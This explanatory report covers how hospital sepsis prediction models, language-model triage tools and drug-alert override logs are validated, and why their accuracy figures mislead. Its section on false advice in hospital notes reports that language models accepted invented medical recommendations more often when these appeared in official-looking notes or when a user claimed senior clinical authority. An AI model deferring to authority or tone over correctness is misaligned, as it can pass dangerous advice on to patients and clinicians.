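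To validate a sepsis model, an outside hospital collects the scores of all its patients over some months and identifies the sepsis cases by a definition that does not use the score. It discards scores recorded after sepsis began, because they are not predictions, and usually keeps each patient's highest remaining score. The most common summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1. The AUROC does not depend on the alert threshold, so it does not measure how many alerts staff would receive.

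### The 2021 validation and Epic's reply

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from IHPI, the university's health policy institute.

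At an alert threshold of 6, the published counts give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity for sepsis was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%. Staff would have received alerts for 18% of all stays. They would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged.

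Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's Healthcare IT News report, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals should do before launch. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also argued that the 183 patients showed the model's value, because staff might otherwise have missed them.

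The threshold argument addresses only part of the criticism. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would also have raised the share of missed cases above 67% and left the AUROC unchanged. The value of finding the 183 depends on the work required, and staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find each one. Local tuning is a stronger point, since version 2 depends on it and performs better.

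### How version 2 performs

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 visits at four American health systems. Each system had tuned version 2 of the model on its own past patients. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

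| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% on the same patients. The new version was better at every site and every threshold. Dutta and colleagues note that Currey and Tarabichi found a similar improvement in an emergency department in 2025, from 0.77 to 0.90.

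The exclusions in the last column of the table raise the measured sensitivity. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. If those patients are counted as cases without a usable warning, the share of sepsis cases caught at the chosen threshold falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

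The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as a correct alert. If a patient's score crosses the threshold on Monday and sepsis begins the following Sunday, an analysis of whole hospital stays counts the alert as correct, even though a nurse who checked the patient on Monday would have found nothing. Wong, Currey and colleagues also tested whether sepsis followed within 12 hours of each score. By that measure, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each correct one.

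In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap at three hospitals near Boston. They used Epic's general version of the model, without local tuning, and a threshold of 25. When they judged it by hospital stay, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged it hour by hour, allowing eight hours for sepsis to appear, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

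Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. In the four-system study, a simulated eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still wrong. Tuttle and colleagues found in their simulation that muting reduced the AUROC to 0.53, which is little better than guessing. They suggest that early false alerts triggered the mute, which then blocked later alerts that would have come just before sepsis began.

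### Labels that stand in for illness

A model learns to predict whatever label its developers give it. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues described a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores and fewer of them qualified for extra care. The program could make this error even if it predicted costs accurately, so checking its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed it.

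Version 1 of the sepsis model had a similar weakness. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told IHPI that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which differ between hospitals and departments, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Patients whose sepsis clinicians missed could not count as cases, although those patients most needed an alert.

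Version 2 no longer uses billing codes, but part of the problem remains. Because Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, a patient nobody treated for infection counts as not having sepsis. If the model correctly flags such a patient and staff ignore the alert, the alert counts as a false alarm in a validation study.

The definition of sepsis can also change a model's measured accuracy. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three definitions across 198,494 visits. Sepsis-3 was met in 2.9% of visits and gave an AUROC of 0.89. A definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was met in 2.0% and gave 0.85, and one based on Medicare's quality measure was met in 1.2% and gave 0.94. A difference in published accuracy between two products may therefore come from the definitions used to test them.

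### Scores that follow the clinician

When a doctor suspects sepsis, the tests and treatment they order enter the record. If the model uses these orders as inputs, its score rises after the doctor has begun to suspect sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage. Version 1 was vulnerable to it because its inputs included antibiotics.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They calculated version 1's accuracy three times, each time removing more of the late scores. They inferred suspicion of sepsis from orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood in severe illness.

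| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before that point and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians acted before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The usual validation method (second row) counts scores until the patient meets that definition, so it includes many from after clinicians had noticed a problem. When the researchers removed those scores, the model did no better than chance.

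A model also has less information to use early in a hospital stay, so leakage explains only part of the fall. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Having less information may therefore account for more than half of the fall in Epic's model, although the two models differ in other ways too.

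Version 2 seems much less dependent on clinicians' actions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC at the four health systems fell by 0.01 to 0.03. At Mass General Brigham it did not fall for scores before cultures and antibiotics, by the Sepsis-3 definition, but it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 for scores before the first lactate order. Another accuracy measure, which rises when sepsis is more common, improved as the AUROC dropped. Counting only scores from before the lactate order may therefore have left a sicker group of patients, who are harder to tell apart, so the drop is not clear evidence of leakage.

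### Chronic organ damage counted as sepsis

Sepsis-3 depends on a change in organ function, so it needs a baseline, as the kidney algorithm did. The definition allows a baseline SOFA score of zero for patients not known to have organ damage. A man may have had a creatinine of 180 µmol/L, which scores two points, for years. If his earlier tests are at another hospital, the software calculates a rise from zero to two, although his old results would show no change. Once a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics for a mild chest infection, the patient meets the definition of sepsis.

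This acute-chronic error in training labels can lead a model to treat stable kidney or liver disease as a sign of sepsis, and the same error in validation labels can make the resulting false alarms count as correct. Among the stays that Kamran and colleagues studied, 46% of patients with sepsis had chronic kidney disease, compared with 28% of the others, and 16% had chronic liver disease, compared with 7%. Chronic illness makes serious infection more likely, so some difference is expected, and the figures do not show how much of it comes from mislabelling.

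*Tracing the Progression of Sepsis in Critically Ill Children* describes a rule-based system from a German children's intensive care unit, with a rule meant to allow for chronic disease. The system checks for failure of the blood's clotting system and raises an alarm when the count of platelets, which help blood to clot, falls below 80,000 per cubic millimetre. For children with certain chronic blood diseases or cancers, it also raises an alarm when the count drops to half of the first value after admission. This second rule catches a sharp fall from a higher level, but a child whose count has been 60,000 for months still triggers the first alarm.

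The system handles its other measure, the INR, which is based on clotting time, differently. The rules ignore a high result if the child has a listed disease that raises the INR. This can hide a new failure in the same patient, as can suppressing kidney alerts for people on dialysis.

The system detected 55 of the 67 episodes that two paediatricians had identified and raised eight false alarms in 270 periods without an episode. The evaluation attributes some of the false alarms to blood loss in surgery but doesn't separately count those caused by chronic disease. None of the studies of Epic's model counted them either. To count them, researchers would have to review the notes of flagged patients and record whether each organ problem was new.

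### Patients and practice change

A model can drift, or lose accuracy over time, without any fault in the software. For example, if doctors order lactate tests mainly when they suspect sepsis, a model may learn to treat the order as a warning sign. If the hospital then starts testing lactate in every emergency patient, the order no longer indicates suspected sepsis, and scores rise for people who are not seriously ill.

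IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. These differences suggest that the model could also become less accurate within one hospital if its patients changed, for example after it opened a large cancer unit.

Dutta and colleagues looked for drift by calculating version 2's accuracy for each week from mid-March to the end of August 2024. They found none, although the training data were about a year old. However, the check covered less than six months and no full winter, when respiratory infections are most common. Staff also could not see the model's scores, so its alerts could not have changed how they worked.

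### When an alert changes the outcome

If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the records show an alert but no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm in a validation study.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without extra treatment, and misses ten others who would also develop it. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 20 cases.

| | If nobody acts on alerts | If staff prevent 20 cases |
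|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged patients who do not | 60 | 80 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model is the same in both columns, but it appears less accurate in the one where it helps patients more. Retraining the model on the second set of records would also lead it to assign low risk to some patients it had correctly flagged.

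Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. A doctor who sees one may order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution, and these orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. If ten of the 60 patients who were not going to develop sepsis have organ problems from another cause, the orders could cause them to be recorded as sepsis cases. The positive predictive value in the second column would rise from 20% to 30%, even though the model had not identified any more patients with sepsis.

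Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this second effect, since version 2 was already sending alerts when they collected their data. They argue that it was probably small because the share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its earlier level and version 2 had replaced an older alert without any other change in how staff worked. But prevented cases lower that share and precautionary orders raise it, so a steady share does not rule out either effect. Withholding some alerts at random and comparing those patients with similar patients whose alerts staff saw would separate the two effects.

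### Safeguards before and after launch

The best time to measure a model's accuracy is before anyone acts on its scores, because the scores cannot yet affect treatment. In silent running, the software scores current patients and stores the results without showing them to staff. It uses the same incomplete and delayed data that a live system would.

Silent running has revealed serious weaknesses. At Mass General Brigham, it showed that most patients flagged by the sepsis model would not have sepsis, whatever the alert threshold. The model worked best in the emergency department, where its AUROC for sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90, compared with 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill. The researchers calculated that the model would be useful only where false alarms have minor consequences. It is therefore better suited to prompting a nurse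 to look at the patient than to prompting a doctor to start antibiotics.

At the hospitals Tuttle and colleagues studied, the silent run revealed 24 false alerts for every true one before clinicians received any of them. Neither study followed what the hospitals did with these findings, so the studies show that silent running can detect a poor model but not that it keeps one out of use. A silent run also cannot show how staff would respond to the alerts.

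A silent run also gives a hospital the data to set its own threshold, though no threshold can correct a misleading label or a missing baseline. Copying another hospital's threshold would be risky. In the four-system study, catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

After launch, hospitals can track the number of alerts, as they do for fixed rules, or recalculate accuracy at intervals. Alert counts are available immediately but hard to interpret. Kamran and colleagues cite research in which Epic's model distinguished sepsis about equally well in patients with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. A jump in alerts may therefore reflect a change in the patients rather than in the model's accuracy. Staff must wait for patient outcomes before they can measure accuracy, and treatment distorts the results.

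A hospital can withdraw a model it finds to be poor, as the four health systems did when they replaced version 1's alerts with version 2's. They kept calculating version 1's scores in the background so that the two versions could be compared. Wong, Currey and colleagues consider the ideal test to be running both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals could not do this because they relied on sepsis alerts for patient care. Other health care organisations have been slow to withdraw version 1, and more than 100 still used it in August 2025, four years after the Michigan validation.

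## Simulated cases given to language models

Alerts from a prediction model can change the outcomes that researchers use to judge it. Vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented patients, avoid this problem because doctors agree in advance on how urgently each patient needs care, and no real patient's treatment depends on the software. Researchers compare the language model's advice with the doctors' answer. They can also change one detail, such as the patient's race, and see whether the advice changes. Real records rarely allow this because real patients differ in many ways at once.

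The studies below of ChatGPT Health, breathing problems, urology and Japanese symptom descriptions tested advice to patients. If such a tool undertriages, or rates a condition as less urgent than it is, no clinician is there to override it. The experiments on stigmatizing details used real records to test tools for emergency staff. The study of false advice in hospital notes used the kind of notes a clinician's tool would read, though it did not test a particular product.

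### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health advice service for the public, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it from 9 to 11 January, when it ran on the model gpt-5-mini thinking. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood tests and pulse. Three physicians independently judged how urgently each of the 60 cases needed care. Half the cases had one correct answer, and the rest were borderline and had two acceptable answers.

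Each case had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether somebody had commented on the symptoms ("My friend said it's nothing serious"), and whether the patient had trouble getting care, for example because of insurance. This gave 960 responses, each from a new conversation. Under the instructions, the system had to use only the information in the message and choose one of four levels of urgency, even if it would normally ask questions first.

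For the cases with one correct answer, the results were:

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The system did best in the middle of the scale and worst at both ends. It sent none of the mildest cases to an emergency department, so its errors there would mostly have led to unnecessary appointments. The errors in the last row could have been fatal, because the system recommended that people in an emergency see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases where the physicians accepted either an emergency visit or an appointment within 48 hours, it recommended the appointment 73% of the time.

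### Two illnesses behind the headline figure

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 came from four cases about two illnesses. One was an asthma exacerbation, in which the airways narrow and breathing becomes difficult. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the failures for each case.

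| Illness | Information in the message | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma exacerbation | Symptoms and measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma exacerbation | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The undertriage rate was 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis. A separate test used four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery. The system sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. If the study had counted all six illnesses together, the headline rate would have been 17% (33 of 192).

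Each of these percentages depends on which illnesses the researchers chose, so none is the rate for emergencies in general. The 16 variants of each case also describe essentially the same patient, so 64 responses are much weaker evidence than responses to 64 different emergencies would be. The study does show that the system can repeatedly undertriage a dangerous asthma attack while recognising better-known emergencies.

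### Whether chronic disease explains the failures

Asthma and type 1 diabetes are chronic diseases, and both patients knew their diagnoses. The system might therefore have made an acute-chronic error, treating a new crisis as part of the usual illness. Its explanations offer little support for this reading.

The asthma patient, aged 36, had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. Peak flow, a measure of how fast a person can breathe out, was 320 litres a minute, compared with a personal best of 520. The message included this baseline, and ChatGPT Health described the problem as a "flare" or "exacerbation", meaning a new worsening, but it underestimated the danger. It treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In one response it correctly identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of inadequate breathing, then discounted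 it because the findings did not prove "immediate respiratory failure".

In the ketoacidosis case, the system usually named the condition and warned that it could get worse. When it undertriaged the patient, it called the ketoacidosis "early or mild" or pointed to reassuring results, such as normal potassium. When the message left out the test results, the system sent the same diabetic patient to the emergency department every time. If the diabetes diagnosis had caused the errors, they should have appeared in that version too.

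Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the system fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is likely to develop over the next few hours. This fits the explanations better, but the study cannot confirm it. The four textbook emergencies differed from the other two both in having unmistakable signs and in not arising from a known chronic disease. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its answer. A better test would describe the same symptoms and measurements in patients with and without a previous diagnosis.

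### How the form of the answer changes the result

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one variant of each of the 60 cases to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region. They changed the wording of the message, the form of the answer or both. For the four emergency cases, the results were:

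| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One of four letters | 21% |

All the failures in the first row came from the asthma case without measurements. ChatGPT Health had undertriaged one of the same four variants (25%), so it may not be much worse than the other models.

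The 50% may partly reflect how the answers were scored. In the free-text answers, models typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high or they could not check it. The four-level scale has no category for "today", and the two language models that scored the answers put this advice in the 24–48 hour category, which counted as undertriage. But the models gave new answers in each format, so the study cannot show how much of the difference came from the advice and how much from the scoring.

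Models sometimes appear to do better in free text than in multiple choice. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered in words. The two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

The study also questions the reference standard. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers did not agree that the asthma patient necessarily needed an emergency department. If the physician is right, 28 of the original 33 failures were not failures. But the three physicians in the original study based their judgement on asthma guidelines, and low peak flow with raised carbon dioxide can mean that breathing is about to fail. The objection is stronger for the version without measurements, because the researchers removed the most worrying evidence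 but kept the emergency label.

### Newer models and other illnesses

Other researchers have tested newer models on patients' questions, generally with lower error rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots in July 2026 on 150 questions about breathing problems, 50 of which described emergencies. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in August 2026 on 50 questions in Chinese, three times each. Half the questions described emergencies, such as a twisted testicle or a kidney infection behind a blockage.

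An older, smaller model did far worse when tested with Japanese symptom descriptions in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026).

| Study | Model | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Grok 4.1 | 22% |
| Cai and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.8-MAX, Ant Afu | 0% |
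| Cai and colleagues | Kimi 3.0 | 1% |
| Cai and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7% |
| Harada | gpt-4o-mini | 99.7–100% |

These figures cannot be used to rank the models, because each study used different questions and definitions. Cai and colleagues point out that their task was fairly easy, with only three levels of urgency and relatively complete descriptions. The task did include misleading cues, such as relatives who played down the symptoms.

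The result for gpt-4o-mini partly reflects its instructions. Harada told the model to behave as a layperson and avoid medical advice, then to choose from ten actions that included resting at home and asking family. For a sudden severe headache that worsened with movement, it usually chose self-care, which was the wrong action, though it often gave the timing as immediate in a separate part of the answer. The urgent cases came from only six scenarios, and no panel of clinicians had checked the benchmark.

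In the urology study, reviewers found dangerous errors in 28 of 900 responses (3.1%), including unsafe instructions for self-treatment. Every model made at least one such error, even those that sent all the emergencies to hospital.

None of these later studies retested ChatGPT Health, so they do not show whether OpenAI has corrected the tool's undertriage of asthma. The breathing study is the most relevant because it included asthma and other acute breathing problems, and even the best chatbot in that study undertriaged 4 of the 50 emergencies.

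### Details that should not change the advice

In the ChatGPT Health study, a comment from another person sometimes changed the advice in borderline cases. The recommended level of care shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a comment and in 8 of 240 without one. The comments could be falsely reassuring or falsely alarming, and only about half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care. Thirty of the 32 shifts with a comment stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Comments had no significant effect in cases with one correct answer.

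Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule one out. Among cases that needed care within 48 hours, the system undertriaged 17% of Black patients and 14% of white patients. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them.

Normal test results also affected a safeguard. The researchers checked whether a banner with a crisis helpline appeared when patients described suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses without test results and in none of the 16 that included normal results, although the tests had no bearing on the risk. The researchers also report that the banner appeared more often for patients who had no method in mind than for those who did. The evidence for this is weak, since the supplement lists the banner in 25 of 128 responses (20%) for patients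 without a method and 16 of 96 (17%) for those with one. The evidence that the banner was unreliable is stronger, because it was missing from more than four-fifths of all the responses.

Tools for emergency staff face a related problem, because medical records contain opinions as well as facts. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, write that clinicians often use stigmatizing language in notes unintentionally, and that it distorts other clinicians' decisions. It may also distort the output of a language model that reads the notes.

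In a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center asked several language models to choose which of two patients to treat first. Alexander (2026) describes the study in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* but does not name the models. The researchers used records from two American hospitals and paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, but only one of whom later got worse. With neutral records, the models did better than chance at picking the patient who would get worse.

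The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary. The highest rates at which any model switched to the other patient, at either hospital, were 9.4% of comparisons for a history of frequent emergency visits and 9.5% for a psychiatric history. A history of frequent visits caused some harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm, although earlier research had found racial and gender bias in GPT-4.

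The researchers expressed the same idea in neutral terms, such as an established patient with several chronic conditions, and in stigmatizing terms. The stigmatizing version caused more harmful switches every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Because the two versions had similar medical meanings, the comparison largely avoids the objection that a history of frequent visits may be relevant, for example if such patients tend to be less ill.

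*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) also found that descriptions of patients could affect emergency triage. It used 32 pairs of positive and negative descriptions that might stand in for a patient's background. A hospital that removes race from a model's input could therefore still get biased advice because of other words in the record.

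### False advice in hospital notes

A detail in a note can also be untrue, like the diabetes diagnosis in the London patient's record. In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, published a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* of how language models respond to false medical statements. They inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. One altered note, described in HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), included advice to "drink cold milk" for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet. The researchers also used health myths from Reddit and 300 cases written by physicians.

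According to *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the models accepted false information about 32% of the time. The rate was almost 47% for hospital notes and 9% for Reddit posts. The most susceptible model accepted 63.6% of false claims, while OpenAI's GPT models did best. According to a commentary on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's website, GPT-4o, a model several generations old, was the least susceptible, and models trained specifically for medicine did worse.

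Published accounts differ on the size of the study. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports nine models and more than a million prompts, while HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* and the scholarly article *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* report 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

Eyal Klang, who helped lead the study, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models' responses more than whether it is correct. The gap between notes and Reddit posts is not enough to prove this, because the two kinds of text also contained different false claims. A model may have learned from the many websites that debunk common health myths, but none of them cover a recommendation that a researcher invented last year. Placing the same false claim in both kinds of text would be a fairer test. The effect of tone is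 better evidence, since models were more likely to agree when the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed the advice.

A model that repeats a false statement has not always made an error. A tool that summarises a discharge note should report the note's recommendation even if it is wrong, and ideally flag the problem, but a tool that advises on treatment should not adopt it. Comparing either tool's output with the note would not reveal that the recommendation is wrong.

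### What a written case leaves out

Whoever writes a simulated case does part of the triage before the model sees it. The asthma message listed the duration of the symptoms, the number of inhaler doses and, in one version, the peak flow. A real patient might mention only a tight chest. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider their test lenient because people leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask a real patient for missing information. In their study, the test ended before the patient could reply, but 37% of free-text answers contained a question, and 60% made the advice to seek more urgent care conditional on information the model lacked, such as a blood sugar reading.

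Neither side has shown which effect is larger. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that every model can ask questions and receive the same information. This would test whether a model asks the right questions, but not whether a frightened person would answer accurately or go to hospital when told to. The Straits Times mentions another study, in *Nature Medicine*, in which asking AI about symptoms was no better than an ordinary internet search at helping people make health decisions.

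Emergencies are also probably far more common in written cases than in real questions. In the urology study, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised every emergency and wrongly sent 4% of the other cases to an emergency department. If one in 100 real questions concerned an emergency, a model with the same error rate would needlessly send about four people there for every one who needed to go.

The tests of tools for emergency staff did not include the staff. A nurse might notice that a patient with a psychiatric history is struggling to breathe and ignore the low priority the model assigned, or might share the prejudice in the notes and accept that priority. Finding out which happens requires studies of people at work, such as the studies of language models in Kenyan clinics.

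## Hospital records of alerts and overrides

Hospital ordering software logs the alerts it shows to prescribers and how they respond. Hospitals therefore hold millions of records of clinicians accepting or rejecting advice, a step that tests with written cases leave out. Most published research on these logs concerns drug alerts.

An entry in a hospital's alert log usually gives the time, the patient, the drug, the type of alert, whether the prescriber went ahead with the order, and any reason they selected for overriding the alert. It does not show whether the alert was right or whether anyone read it. A doctor who overrides a drug interaction warning and then orders the recommended blood test looks the same in the log as one who dismisses the warning without reading it. The log omits what happened to the patient, and it has no entry when an alert should have fired but didn't. At the children's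 hospital that Raban and colleagues studied, the ordering software offered no decision support for about two-thirds of the errors that its design or use had contributed to.

The override rate depends on whether postponing an alert counts as overriding it. The blood pressure alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* fired 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 742 times (60%). They chose "remind me next visit" another 182 times. Including those postponements raises the rate to 74%.

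### How often prescribers override drug alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, reviewed allergy alerts alone and found override rates of over 90% in some systems then in use.

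Override rates vary partly because the mix of alerts differs. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, prescribers overrode 82% to 97% of dose alerts but 46% to 95% of allergy alerts. The lowest overall rate, 46.2%, comes from a hospital study by Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*. According to HealthExec's *75% of medication alert overrides pose harm to patients*, prescribers in the same study overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. The 46.2% rate presumably includes other types of alert. HealthExec's headline contradicts its own article, which reports that 60% of the overrides were appropriate.

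Override rates also vary by setting. One study in the review found that doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in an emergency department and 57% on general wards. Hospitals differ in how many alerts they allow. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient drug orders, and prescribers overrode 95% of all alerts. The primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had removed unimportant interaction alerts, and prescribers accepted 40% of the rest.

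### What a 90% override rate can mean

Suppose that three hospitals each log 1,000 alerts and 900 overrides.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alerts | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Right alerts overridden | 5 | 450 | 45 |
| Wrong alerts | 950 | 500 | 950 |
| Wrong alerts overridden | 895 | 450 | 855 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Overrides that were appropriate | 99% | 50% | 95% |

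Hospital A has poor alerts, but its doctors are attentive and follow 45 of the 50 correct ones. Hospital B has much better alerts, but its doctors ignore nearly all of them. The override rate doesn't show this difference, so researchers also ask how many overrides were appropriate.

Doctors at Hospital C override 90% of right alerts and 90% of wrong ones, yet 95% of their overrides are appropriate because so few of the alerts are right. That measure therefore can't distinguish Hospital C from Hospital A. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare how often doctors override right alerts with how often they override wrong ones, which means reviewing accepted alerts as well.

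### How reviewers judge an override

Most of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review used a similar method:

1. Doctors, pharmacists and sometimes nurses write criteria for each type of alert, using guidelines and their own experience.
2. Researchers draw a sample of overrides from the log.
3. Two reviewers separately read each patient's chart and apply the criteria, checking, for example, kidney function and whether the patient has taken the drug before.
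4. The reviewers discuss any disagreement, and a third person decides if they cannot settle it.

The reviewers usually agreed, with kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This means that they applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong. Some criteria accept a doctor's stated plan as a good reason for an override. For example, Poly and colleagues list "will monitor as recommended" as an acceptable reason for overriding a dose alert, but they also warn that nothing confirmed that doctors had monitored their patients.

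*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Reviewers judged 338 of the 496 appropriate (68%). The other 158 put patients at risk of harm such as a sharp fall in blood pressure (45 cases) or heart damage (26), though these were risks, not recorded injuries. The share of appropriate overrides might be higher or lower among prescribers who override alerts less often.

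### Harm after overrides in intensive care

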